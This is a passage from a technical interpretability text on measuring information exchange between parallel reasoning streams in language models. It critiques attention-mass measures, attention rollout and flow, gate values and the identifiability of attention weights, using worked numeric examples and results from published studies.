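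*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) identifies sink tokens from the hidden state instead. It finds that, in models that answer questions about images, sink tokens have extreme values in a few fixed entries of the hidden-state vector. For models built on LLaMA-2, these are entries 1415 and 2533. A token counts as a sink if the larger of its values in those entries is at least 20 times the root mean square of the whole vector. This test doesn't depend on the attention weights it is supposed to correct.

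Kang and colleagues also checked whether the flagged image tokens were dispensable. Blocking attention to them hardly changed performance, while blocking the same number of random image tokens caused a significant drop. They then scored each head by the share of its image attention that goes to tokens other than sinks. With a peer's tokens in place of the image's, the same ratio becomes

$$r=\frac{\text{weight on the peers' non-sink tokens}}{\text{weight on all the peers' tokens}}$$

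This ratio doesn't measure the total weight on peers, so a head with almost no weight on them can still have an $r$ of 1. Kang and colleagues avoid the equivalent problem by first discarding heads that put less than 0.2 of their weight on the image.

Sink strength also varies between heads, so it matters whether we remove the sink before or after averaging. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, *Surgery* (2026) finds a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 and a weak one in the first head of layer 1. Suppose one head gives the sink 0.90, peers 0.05 and its own stream 0.05, while a second gives them 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. If we remove the sink from each head, rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1 and then average, peers get 0.31. If we average before removing the sink and rescaling, they get 0.15. Removing the sink first counts both heads equally, even though the first puts only 0.10 of its attention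 outside the sink, so averaging first is usually closer to what the layer as a whole reads.

Some designers add a learned sink to the model to absorb spare attention. In the experiments in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), the learned sink did this in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. Even a model with a learned sink therefore needs to be checked head by head.

Leaving out sinks assumes that they carry no useful information. This is uncertain for punctuation, because the vector at a full stop can contain information about the sentence before it. Reporting the attention mass both with and without the suspected sinks is safer.

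### Indirect transfer

Even a perfectly corrected attention mass counts only direct reading, so it misses every later use of a lemma that A has already stored at its own positions. It also misses indirect transfer. If B has read C and A then reads B, content from C can reach A even though A gives C no weight.

An example with two layers and three positions shows this. Let $b$ be a token of B's lemma, $x$ a token that A writes soon afterwards, and $y$ a much later token of A. In layer 1, $x$ places 0.6 of its attention on $b$ and 0.4 on itself, while $y$ attends only to itself. In layer 2, $y$ places 0.8 of its attention on $x$ and 0.2 on itself. The direct mass of $y$ on $b$ is zero in both layers, but there is a route from $b$ through $x$ to $y$.

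The order of the layers matters. If $x$ read $b$ only in layer 2, $y$ could not read the result in that same layer, because each layer computes its keys and values from the vectors that enter it.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to follow such routes. Both treat the network as a graph. Each position in each layer is a node, and the attention weights are the strengths of the connections between one layer and the next. The residual connection, which carries a position's own vector forward, also needs an edge. Abnar and Zuidema give it half of the total. If $W$ is a layer's table of attention weights, averaged over heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix, the table they use is

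$$A=0.5\,W+0.5\,I$$

In the example, $x$ now has a weight of 0.3 on $b$ and 0.7 on itself in layer 1. In layer 2, $y$ has a weight of 0.4 on $x$ and 0.6 on itself.

Attention rollout multiplies the strengths along each path and adds up the products, which is the same as multiplying the tables of successive layers. The only path from $y$ to $b$ goes through $x$, so rollout gives B a share of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, compared with zero under direct mass. The remaining shares are 0.28 from $x$ and 0.60 from $y$ itself, and the three add up to 1.

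Attention flow treats the strengths as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could pass from one end to the other. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the flow from $b$ to $y$ is the smaller of 0.4 and 0.3, which is 0.3. The method calculates this maximum separately for each source, so the results aren't shares and don't have to add up to 1. Here they are 0.3 for $b$, 0.4 for $x$ and 0.6 for $y$, a total of 1.3.

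To test rollout and flow, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much the prediction changed. Raw attention in the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a larger model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, they compared the scores with gradients instead. All three correlations were between 0.09 and 0.14, so rollout and flow were hardly better than raw attention.

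These models process the whole text at once, with no mask. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in a model that generates text from left to right, both methods will be biased towards early tokens, because more positions can attend to them. They recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to.

Sinks make the bias much worse. Suppose the first token is a sink that receives half of the attention in every layer. A rollout halves attention weights, so each step moves a quarter of the remaining weight to the sink. None of it leaves, because the first token attends only to itself. After $L$ layers the sink holds $1-0.75^L$ of the total, which is 94% after 10 layers and more than 99.9% after 28. Without a correction, a rollout over a deep model would credit nearly everything to the first token of the prompt.

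Rollout also performed poorly on generative models in *AtMan* (2023), which adapted it to them and compared it with a method that suppresses attention to parts of the input. On questions about a text passage, rollout found the relevant words with an average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for suppression. On images, rollout produced large artefacts at the last two patches, possibly because of the mask. *AtMan* also found that attention flow required too much computation for large language models. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that flow takes $dn^2$ times as many operations as rollout for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, or about 47 million times as many for 28 layers and 1,300 tokens.

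A high flow also doesn't mean the information had the expected effect. Tang and colleagues computed the flow from negation words in the source sentence to the part of the model that writes the translation. The group averages were between 0.70 and 0.91, both for negations that the model translated and for those it dropped. The correlation between flow and outcome never exceeded 0.15.

Attention rollout uses only the attention weights and leaves out the value vectors they multiply. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words like "influence" only for what the rollout calculation passes on, not for what happens to the model's hidden states.

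Rollout can also miss B's contribution when A uses it most openly, by writing B's result in its own text. Suppose A reads B's lemma and writes "5" as its next token. The "5" then enters the network as part of A's text, so a rollout from any later token stops there and counts the contribution as A's. The choice of "5" depended on B, but the graph used for rollout has no edge for sampling.

### Reasoning as flow over an attention graph

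*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind Bridge) applies flow graphs to long chains of reasoning. Its method, FlowTracer, averages the attention weights over all heads and the middle third of the layers to get one number, $W_{ik}$, for the link from an earlier token $i$ to a later token $k$.

FlowTracer then asks how much of each token's influence can reach the final answer. Working backwards from the answer, it computes for every earlier token

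$$h(i)=\sum_{k>i}W_{ik}\,h(k)$$

and uses the result to rescale the links:

$$W'_{ik}=\frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}$$

The new weights leaving each token add up to 1, and links to dead ends disappear. The method then sends one unit of flow from the question through the rescaled graph to the answer. It counts tokens that carry a lot of this flow as important.

The rescaling identifies routes well but discards how much flows along them. Suppose a lemma has a link of 0.4 to an abandoned calculation from which nothing reaches the answer, and a link of 0.01 to a token with an $h$ of 0.5. Then $h$ for the lemma is 0.005, and the rescaled links are 0 and 1, so all the lemma's flow takes the useful route, however weak that route was. To measure exchange between streams, one could start one unit of flow at a peer's tokens, but the whole unit would reach the answer whenever any route existed. The value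 of $h$ before the rescaling would measure the strength of the exchange.

Averaging attention weights across layers also creates paths that information cannot take. Suppose token $x$ attends to token $b$ in layer 20, and token $y$ attends to $x$ in layer 15. The averaged graph contains a path from $b$ to $y$ through $x$, but layer 15 runs before layer 20, so $y$ cannot receive what layer 20 adds to $x$ by this path.

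Dong and colleagues tested whether the selected tokens matter. On school mathematics problems, they blocked attention to 20% of the tokens in a solution by Qwen3-4B-Base and let the model continue.

| Blocked tokens | Answer changed | Correctness reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

The ranking clearly contains information, although blocking random tokens already changes nearly a third of the answers. Many of the high-flow tokens are punctuation marks, line breaks and repeated variable names. These include typical sink tokens, but blocking the high-flow set still did considerable damage, which is a good reason not to exclude all punctuation from a measure of exchange. One weakness of the test is that blocking tokens that receive a lot of attention also shifts that attention elsewhere, which could itself disturb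 the model.

They then used the flow scores in reinforcement learning, giving the 40% of tokens with the highest scores 1.5 times the usual weight. For the 8-billion-parameter model with short contexts, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 43.4%, compared with 39.4% for standard training and 41.3% when they chose the tokens by raw attention. Attention from the middle layers worked better than an average over all layers. When they used the scores directly as training weights for the smaller model, its average accuracy fell from 37.1% to 28.7%. So the scores were useful for ranking tokens, but their size did not reliably measure importance.

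The method needs a clearly marked answer. Dong and colleagues expect its graphs to be noisier for very long texts. They tested it on single chains of reasoning, so its value for parallel streams is unknown.

### A model reading its own earlier solutions

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison between isolated and connected attempts. It tests independent attempts (parallel sampling) against sequential sampling, in which a model writes one solution after another and can read earlier ones. The sequential model had more information, but for the same number of solutions it generally did worse on competition mathematics and programming.

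Gu and colleagues first ruled out two simple explanations. Combining the sequential solutions in the same way as the parallel ones didn't close the gap. Long contexts didn't seem to be the problem either, because the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed between 61% and 63% when they put up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before programming problems. But on mathematics problems, Qwen3-14B's solutions were less varied when it could see all its earlier ones. Their average score on one similarity measure was 0.962, compared with 0.921 for independent solutions. In one chain, the seventh and eighth solutions used almost the same argument and both gave 147 instead of the correct answer, 735.

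The attention maps of Qwen3-14B show slanted stripes running across the earlier solutions. Such stripes are typical of induction heads, which match the current passage to an earlier one and attend to what followed it. As the model writes the new solution, the head's attention moves forward through the old one. The maps showed one stripe per earlier solution when one, three or seven were in view. The stripes appeared whether the earlier solutions were right, wrong or mixed.

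Gu and colleagues' texts were over 10,000 tokens long, so each cell of their maps shows the largest weight in a block of 64 by 64 positions, which affects how strong the stripes look. If a stripe has one weight of 0.5 in each row of a block and zeros elsewhere, the cell shows 0.5. If the cell showed the block's average instead, it would be 0.008, and the stripe would probably vanish from the plot. Taking the maximum is a reasonable way to find a thin pattern, but we can't tell from the colour how much total attention an earlier solution received.

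Gu and colleagues conclude that the model copies from its earlier solutions and therefore explores less. The attention maps alone can't establish this, because an induction head responds to matching text, and solutions to the same problem match closely even when the model can't see the earlier ones. The stripes in the maps could partly result from the similarity rather than cause it. The similarity scores are stronger evidence because they compare a model that could see its earlier solutions with one that could not.

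## What does a gate value say about exchange at a given layer?

The meaning of a gate value depends on the kind of gate and on what the gate multiplies. A high value at layer 20 doesn't necessarily mean that much of the exchange takes place there. Gates can look simpler to interpret than attention mass because, if a model has one gate per layer, a researcher can read a few dozen numbers from the stored weights, without running the model on any text, and plot them against depth.

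### Kinds of gate

The simplest gate is a free scalar, one trainable number per layer that stays the same for every token and every question. *Latent Bridge* (Wang, Qu et al., 2026) uses such gates in POND, a method in which a large model only reads the text while a small model writes the answer. The small model attends to extra keys and values that a trained bridge computes from the large model's internal states. A free scalar can show a layer's fixed setting, but not when an exchange takes place.

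A sigmoid gate that depends on the input takes a new value between 0 and 1 at every token. LACE has one value per token and vector entry. *DreamX-Creator* (2026), which generates video and sound as two linked streams, has one per token and attention head, computed from the receiving token and the material that attention has just collected from the other stream. Such gates can show at which tokens the path opens, provided that the plot doesn't average the differences away. In *Morphology-Guided Cross-Task Coupling for Joint Building Height and Footprint Estimation* (2026), for example, the average gate values for the 48 separate vector entries ranged from about 0.13 to 0.89. The average per map cell was 0.52 and hardly varied, which by itself would suggest an even mix everywhere. LACE's per-token plots could hide a similar spread.

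When a binary gate like those in Cache-to-Cache is closed, the path adds nothing at that layer. If the gate is open, something may pass, but the gate value doesn't show how much. Some binary gates are set by a rule instead of learned. *Improving Joint Audio-Video Generation with Cross-Modal Context Learning* (2026) sets the gate to 1 when the model generates sound and video together and to 0 when it generates only one of them.

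POND also has an optional router, which scores the stored entries from the large model and keeps the $k$ highest for each query. As in BatchParScale, selection goes by rank, and if there are fewer than $k$ entries the router keeps them all. Wang and colleagues prove that dropping the rest changes the layer's attention output by at most

$$2B\,|\tanh g|\,\delta$$

where $B$ is the maximum length of the value vectors, $g$ is the gate's trainable number and $\delta$ is the share of attention that the dropped entries would have received. The router's score does not appear in this bound. A high score therefore says that an entry was available for reading, and the amount read depends on the attention weights, the values and the gate.

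### Why researchers plot gates by depth

Links between streams add computing time. Bridge links its streams in every layer, while LACE and *DreamX-Creator* link theirs only in the second half of the network. If gate values showed which layers use the links, a designer could leave them out of the others.

Such plots go back at least to *Flamingo* (2022), a model that answers questions about images. *Flamingo* adds new cross-attention layers to a frozen, pretrained language model so that text tokens can attend to the image. It multiplies the output of each new layer by the tanh of a trainable number that starts at zero, so the new layers add nothing at first.

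In the 3-billion-parameter version of Flamingo, the absolute gate values rose quickly from zero in all layers and seemed to grow with depth. *Flamingo*, in its appendix, interprets the quick rise as a sign that every layer uses the image, but draws no firm conclusion from the growth with depth, because the size of the activations before the gate may also vary between layers.

The quick rise is also weak evidence. While a gate is at zero, it also blocks the training signal to the layer behind it. Wang and colleagues derive this for POND, where the gates can learn on the first training step but the network that compresses the large model's states cannot. The gate has to move away from zero before the path can learn anything useful, so some early growth would occur even if the path later contributed little.

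### A "direct readout" of memory use

Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025), in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, make a stronger claim for their gates. Their model works on a single text, but it reads its own earlier sentences through a gated path much like the ones between streams. It processes one sentence at a time and cannot attend to the tokens of earlier sentences. It turns each finished sentence into one vector and keeps the last 40 vectors in a memory. Six of the twelve layers read this memory through cross-attention, and each multiplies the result by a free scalar gate. A value of 1 leaves the result unchanged, and a larger value amplifies it.

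In three training runs, the gate values rose early, then more slowly, and ended higher in the deeper layers. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland call the gate a "direct readout" of how heavily the model weights its memory at each depth, because no such factor scales the layer's self-attention. They suggest that the deeper layers rely more on memory, and cite as support an ablation that raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 29.8 to 35.0.

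The ablation changed how the model learned but left the gates and the reading path in place. Normally, errors in predicting later sentences adjust the weights that produced the earlier sentence vectors. The ablated model lacked this feedback, but it still stored a vector for every sentence, and all six layers could still read them. The higher perplexity shows that the vectors are much less useful when they aren't trained to help predict later sentences. This supports the claim that memory content matters to the whole model, but doesn't show which layers depend on it.

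Setting one layer's gate to zero at a time and measuring the loss would test the claim about depth. If the ablated model's gates grew just as large over a much poorer memory, gate size would not reflect how useful the memory is.

One route out of the memory also bypasses the gates. The model replaces each sentence's start marker with the vector of the previous sentence, and ordinary self-attention can read that vector without passing through a gate. Training without this route raised perplexity only to 30.2, so the gated path can mostly compensate for its absence. But a model with both routes may still use the ungated one heavily.

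### The same model with different gates

Comparing free scalar gates across layers has a more basic problem. Let $c$ be the vector that attention has collected, $W_O$ the layer's output matrix and $g$ the gate. The update is $g\,cW_O$, and

$$\frac{g}{2}\,\left(c\cdot 2W_O\right)=g\,cW_O$$

Halving the gate and doubling the matrix leaves the output unchanged for every input. Multiplying each layer's gate into its matrix and then setting all the gates to 1 would turn the plot of gates by depth into a flat line, but the model would produce the same text. The original pattern therefore can't be a property of the model's behaviour.

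This also applies to a gate's growth during training, because the matrices change too. The sign of a gate means nothing by itself, since flipping the signs of both the gate and the matrix has no effect. *Flamingo* therefore loses no information by plotting absolute values.

Gates might still track real differences between layers if the matrices stayed at similar scales. This is possible because training doesn't choose between these equivalent versions at random. Gates and matrices start from set values, and the optimiser adjusts them under the same rules in every layer. But verifying that the scales are similar requires measuring the updates, and we could then compare the layers using those measurements instead of the gates.

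In the sentence-memory model, gate values could rise with depth even if later layers don't rely more on memory. All six layers read the same stored vectors, but in many transformers the residual stream vector gets longer with depth because every layer adds to it. If it were five times as long at layer 12 as at layer 2, an update at layer 12 would have to be five times as large to shift it by the same proportion. Higher gate values in later layers may therefore only offset this growth, keeping the memory's influence constant.

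In POND the exact trade between gate and matrix isn't available, because the same output matrix handles both the small model's own text and the material from the large model. Wang and colleagues write the layer's attention output as

$$A=A^{\text{txt}}+\tanh(g)\,\alpha\,\left(A^{z}-A^{\text{txt}}\right)$$

where $A^{\text{txt}}$ is what attention collects from the small model's own text, $A^{z}$ is what it collects from the large model's entries and $\alpha$ is the share of attention that those entries receive. This share corresponds to cross-stream attention mass and changes with every token. Suppose one layer has a gate of 0.9 and an $\alpha$ of 0.02, and another has a gate of 0.3 and an $\alpha$ of 0.5. The combined factors are 0.018 and 0.15, so the layer with the lower gate mixes in about eight times as large a share of the large model's material.

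Other weights can also do much of what a gate does when combining inputs. *DeepMLF* (2025), a multimodal sentiment model, reached an accuracy of 87.15% with sigmoid gates that started at 0.5, 87.01% with tanh gates that started at 0, and 86.86% without gates. The three results are within a third of a percentage point of each other, although *DeepMLF* treats their order as an advantage for sigmoid gates.

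### Multiplying the gate by the content

The rescaling argument is weaker for a sigmoid gate that depends on the input, because half of a sigmoid is not another sigmoid. The closest approximation is to subtract ln 2 (about 0.69) from the gate's input, which halves $g/(1-g)$. This lowers a gate of 0.02 to 0.0101, almost exactly half, but lowers a gate of 0.8 only to 0.67. Doubling the output matrix would therefore almost cancel the change where the gates are nearly closed, but would change the model where they are open. If one layer's gates are all very low, the reason may still be only that its output matrix is large.

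Even where the gate's value is fixed, the magnitude of the content it multiplies can vary. In LACE, one could double the vectors that the side path collects and halve both the output matrix and the gate's weights on those vectors without changing the gate values or the outputs. The content's magnitude can therefore be compared between layers only after the output matrix has converted the content into an update to the residual stream.

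Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026), in *Some Tokens Think, Others Remember*, take the size of the update into account. Each layer of their model has two parallel paths, a deep one that applies the same weights several times and a wide one that applies a larger network once. Each path has its own sigmoid gate at every token. Frey and colleagues point out that the raw gate value ignores how large a path's update is, and they report the deep path's share instead:

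$$\rho_d=\frac{g_d\,\lVert\Delta_d\rVert}{g_d\,\lVert\Delta_d\rVert+g_w\,\lVert\Delta_w\rVert}$$

Here $g_d$ and $g_w$ are the gates of the deep and wide paths, and the deltas are the changes each path would make to the vector without its gate. The deep share was 0.28 to 0.40 in the middle of the network and rose to 0.5 to 0.6 in the last two layers. Both paths process the same stream, but the formula would also work for comparing an update from peers with one from the stream's own text.

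The following invented example compares three layers of one model, each with a single gate value at the current token.

| | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Norm of the content before the gate | 0.5 | 6 | 5 |
| Norm of the update | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Norm of the residual stream | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Update relative to the residual stream | 2% | 5% | 1% |

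The gate value is largest at layer 8, followed by layers 16 and 24. The norm of the update is largest at layer 16, followed by 24 and 8, and the relative update is largest at layer 16, followed by 8 and 24. A plot of the gates alone would show exchange fading steadily with depth, even though both update measures peak at the middle layer.

In most current transformers, the relative update better indicates a layer's influence. Later layers usually rescale the residual vector to a standard length before using it, so an update of norm 1 has much less effect on a vector of norm 100 than on one of norm 20. The relative update still measures only size, not whether later layers use the update.

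If a gate has a separate value for each vector entry, the content has to be multiplied by the gate before any averaging. For example, if the content is (0, 4) and the gate is (0.9, 0.1), the average gate value is 0.5. Multiplying the content by that average gives a vector of length 2, but the gate actually lets through (0, 0.4), which has length 0.4. Bridge avoids this problem because it has no gate, and Dong and colleagues report the size of its updates directly.

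### Cache-to-Cache

The binary gates in Cache-to-Cache avoid the rescaling problem because no matrix can undo a multiplication by zero. Each layer has its own gate because of an experiment with a single 28-layer model. Fu and colleagues placed solved examples before a multiple-choice question, let the model process everything, and then deleted the examples from the cache. The question's keys and values remained, and they contained information from the examples. Accuracy was 58.42% with the plain question, 62.34% with the examples deleted after processing, and 63.39% with the examples still in the cache.

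They then enriched one layer at a time and kept the plain cache in the other 27. Only enriching layer 4 or layer 16 raised accuracy above that of the plain question, by 0.10 and 0.03 percentage points, too little to distinguish from noise. Enriching layer 14 lowered accuracy the most, by 4.18 points. On average, enriching a single layer lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, although enriching all 28 raised it by 3.9.

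The effects of the layers are clearly not additive, possibly because the model performs poorly when one layer of the cache comes from a different run than the rest. A later test of the full method is consistent with this explanation. When Fu and colleagues replaced the Receiver's cache with the fused one for a growing fraction of the tokens, accuracy first fell, and it rose steadily only after the fraction passed one half. A layer's usefulness therefore depends on the rest of the cache, so an open gate at layer 14 would not show that layer 14 helps by itself.

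Fu and colleagues also enriched several layers at once, chosen by their results in the single-layer test. Enriching the best few, such as the top five, gave slightly higher accuracy than enriching all layers, while enriching the worst lowered accuracy. They ranked and tested the layers on the same benchmark, which probably inflated the best group's accuracy. The results are a good reason to try separate gates, but the experiment had no Sharer or fuser, so it can't show whether trained gates open in the layers where a Sharer helps.

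The trained gates differed greatly between two sets of runs. After training on a large general dataset, more than 98% of them were open, but in some of these layers the average weight on the projected keys was below 0.1. The fuser sets this weight separately for each question, so the projected keys could contribute very little even when the gate was open. After training on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, only 52.67% of the gates were open, and most of the open layers had average weights above 0.4.

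Fu and colleagues conclude that general training keeps most gates open and uses the weights for fine control, whereas training for one task selects fewer layers and relies on them more. But general training ran for 1,929 steps and MMLU training for only 116, and the averages cover different sets of model pairs, with only one pair in common. An average close to one half could also arise if many gates started out between open and closed and the short training barely moved them. Running both datasets for the same number of steps on the same pairs would settle whether the data explain the difference.

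The shared pair's accuracy gives a reason not to treat the number of open gates as a measure of exchange. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, the Receiver scored 35.53% alone, 42.92% after general training and 46.50% after MMLU training. MMLU training produced fewer open gates but a larger gain in accuracy, at least on this test, which closely resembles its training data.

Adding gates to the fuser raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 44.88% to 47.95%, although the score on MMLU-Redux fell slightly. These results come from general training, which leaves almost every gate open, so closing unhelpful layers can explain little of the gain. The gates may have helped mainly during training, when their random noise sometimes weakens a layer's contribution and may keep the fuser from relying too much on any one layer. Fu and colleagues do not test this explanation.

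### Gates that stay open

Cache-to-Cache, POND and the sentence-memory model all learn by predicting the next token, and nothing in their training objectives penalises an open gate. Training pushes a gate to close only if the path behind it makes predictions worse. If the gate has one setting for all questions, the path must make predictions worse on average across the training set. A layer that helps with one question in a hundred and has no effect on the rest would keep its gate open.

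Training can suppress a useless path without closing its gate. Suppose the gate is 0.95 and the output matrix shrinks until the content has a norm of 0.01. The update then has a norm of less than 0.01, but the gate value is still 0.95. The gate's gradient is proportional to the content it multiplies, so once the content has almost vanished, little gradient remains to lower the gate.

Weight decay, a common training rule that pulls weights towards zero, does not reliably close gates either. It pulls a free scalar or tanh gate towards closed if designers apply it to that gate. A sigmoid gate with zero weights has a value of 0.5, so weight decay tends to leave it half open. A designer who wants gates on unused paths to close has to build that into the model or its training, for example by using gates that can reach exactly zero.

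### Comparisons that remain valid

The safest comparison is between tokens at the same gate, because every token in a layer passes through the same matrices. If an input-dependent gate is 0.9 at one token and 0.1 at another, and the contents have the same norm, the path adds nine times as much at the first token. The norms must be reported too, since content with ten times the norm at the second token would reverse the order. Free scalar gates don't allow this comparison because they have the same value at every token.

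Frey and colleagues tested whether such differences between tokens matter by shuffling the gate values among the tokens of each sequence, which left the average unchanged. Prediction loss rose by 0.51 to 0.94 nats per token, a substantial increase, so the model depends on which token gets which value.

Forcing arithmetic tokens to use only the wide path raised the loss on school mathematics problems by 2.30 nats. As a control, forcing the same number of random tokens to use only that path raised it by 1.93 nats. Most of the increase came from imposing gate values that the model had not learned to handle, and only the remaining 0.37 nats reflected arithmetic tokens' particular need for the deep path.

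Comparing the same gate before and after a peer's text changes is also valid, because the weights stay fixed. Suppose stream A's gate is 0.8 while A reads stream B's lemma and drops to 0.2 when we replace the lemma with an irrelevant sentence. If nothing else changes, the drop shows that the gate responds to B's text, but not that A's answer depends on that text.

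## Why can a stream receive much attention and contribute little?

The effect of a gate or an attention weight depends on the vector it multiplies. A large weight on a peer can have little effect if the peer's vector is short, if another vector cancels it, or if the reading stream already has the same vector at one of its own positions.

### Short vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output at position $i$ as

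$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, and $f(x_j)$ is what the head would add if all of its attention were on position $j$. Suppose a head in stream A puts 0.8 of its weight on a line break in stream B, where $f$ has length 0.05, and 0.2 on one of A's own tokens, where $f$ has length 4. The products have lengths 0.04 and 0.8, so A's own token contributes twenty times as much as the line break despite receiving a quarter of the weight.

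Kobayashi and colleagues looked for this pattern in BERT, an early transformer trained to fill in missing words, by running it on 992 extracts from Wikipedia. BERT's heads put a lot of weight on the marker that separates two paragraphs, a kind of token that often acts as an attention sink, but the vectors they collected there were short. The mismatch was strongest for this separator, where the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, compared with −0.25 for full stops and commas and −0.06 for ordinary words.

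For ordinary words, large weights didn't systematically go with short vectors, but the vectors still varied in length, from 0.96 to 12.66 in one head. Rare words tended to have longer vectors than common ones (a rank correlation of 0.75), while the weights hardly depended on rarity (0.06). A plot of BERT's weights would therefore not show that common words contribute less to its heads' outputs.

### Vectors that cancel

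Suppose stream A puts 0.3 of its attention weight on a token of B with the vector (0, 4), 0.3 on a token of C with the vector (0, −4), and 0.4 on its own token with the vector (1, 0). The output is (0.4, 0). B and C get 60% of the weight, and each of their weighted vectors is three times as long as A's, but the two cancel. This could happen if B had concluded that a number is prime, C had concluded that it isn't, and the model represented the two conclusions as opposite directions. B and C still take weight away from A's own token, which would otherwise have contributed (1, 0).

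One head can also add a vector that another head removes, and analyzing one head at a time doesn't reveal this cancellation.

### Vectors that coincide

Suppose A's own token and B's token both have the vector (3, 4). With weights of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, the head outputs (3, 4). Swapping the weights raises the cross-stream attention mass from 0.1 to 0.9, but the output is still (3, 4).

This case is likely when streams share a prompt. Bridge's prompt phase is the extreme example: the streams' vectors are identical, so the weights carry no information about exchange. Including that phase in an average can distort it badly. If eight streams have a peer mass of 0.875 over a 100-token prompt and an average of 0.20 over the next 300 tokens, the average over all 400 is 0.37.

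The prompt appears only once in a shared cache, but the streams may all start by restating the problem, which leaves several copies of the same words. Rotary encoding doesn't change value vectors. In the first layer of a model that uses it, the value vector depends only on the token, so "prime" has exactly the same value vector wherever any stream writes it. In deeper layers, the copies' value vectors gradually diverge because their contexts differ. In Group Think, a peer's position offset can therefore shift attention weight from one copy of a word to another with little or no change in the head's output.

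If the vectors are only similar, we can separate what the peer adds. With a weight of $a$ on B and the rest on A, the output is

$$(1-a)\,v_A+a\,v_B=v_A+a\,(v_B-v_A)$$

Stream B changes stream A's output by B's weight times the difference between their vectors. If A's vector is (3, 4) and B's is (3.2, 4), raising B's weight from 0.1 to 0.9 changes the output by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, about 3% of its length.

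The weights would matter, however, if B's content changed. Suppose an experimenter replaces B's vector with (3, −4) and holds the weights fixed. With a weight of 0.1 on B, the output becomes (3, 3.2), and with a weight of 0.9 it becomes (3, −3.2). A stream can thus depend on a peer's content even when that content gives it no new information. A claim that A draws on B should specify whether A depends on B's content or gets new information from it.

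### Many sets of weights, one output

Different attention weights can give the same output even when no two vectors are equal. In this hypothetical example, a head attends to two tokens from stream A and two from stream B.

| Position | Vector | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first token | (2, 1) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A, second token | (1, 2) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B, first token | (2, 2) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
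| B, second token | (1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Output | | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |

The mass on B is 0.2 with one set and 0.8 with the other, so nobody could work out the mass from the output.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. They prove that this generally fails for long texts. Let $d_s$ be the number of positions and $d_v$ the number of entries in each value vector. A change in the weights leaves the output the same if the changes, multiplied by the value vectors, add up to zero in each of the $d_v$ entries. The changes themselves must also add up to zero, so that the weights still sum to 1. This makes $d_v+1$ conditions on $d_s$ numbers, which leaves at least

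$$d_s-d_v-1$$

independent directions in which the weights can move. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive. With 1,300 positions and value vectors of 128 entries, there are at least 1,171 such directions.

This guarantees infinitely many alternatives, but they may not be very different from the original. A weight close to zero can hardly fall further, which limits how far the weights can move in any direction that lowers it. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, the alternatives may all be close to the original.

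Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so raw and effective attention are identical for texts of up to 64 tokens. Beyond that, the correlation between them falls as the text gets longer. BERT's middle layers show a peak in raw attention to the separator that disappears in effective attention, which fits the finding that the separator's vectors are small in magnitude.

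Effective attention weights can't be read as shares, because they don't always add up to 1 and some can be negative. In the example above, both sets of weights reduce to 0.24, 0.24, 0.32 and 0.16, which add up to 0.95. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that removes the ambiguity and keeps the weights a probability distribution.

The correction also discards information about how strongly the head would respond to a change in B. Effective attention gives B a total of 0.47 under both sets of weights. But if both of B's vectors changed by the same amount, with the weights fixed, the output would shift by 0.2 times that amount under the first set and 0.8 times under the second.

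*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that Brunner and colleagues ignored how the model produces its weights. A head's 1,300 weights can't vary freely, because they all come from matching one query with the keys. If the keys stay fixed and the query has 128 entries, only those 128 numbers can change, and the result must match an output of 128 entries. By this rough count, usually no continuous range of alternative weights remains. The size of the keys therefore matters as well as that of the values, and the model may be unable to produce many of the alternatives in the proof.

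### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers already disagreed in 2019 about whether alternative attention weights count against a heat map if the model could not reach them. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should change the prediction. They tested this mainly on recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and then combine its words through a single attention layer. The tasks were text classification, question answering and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

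On film reviews, the rank correlation between the attention weights and a gradient-based measure was weak, at about 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order. It was about 0.65 in a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network in the first model lowers the correlation, because the vector at each word may already contain information from all the other words.

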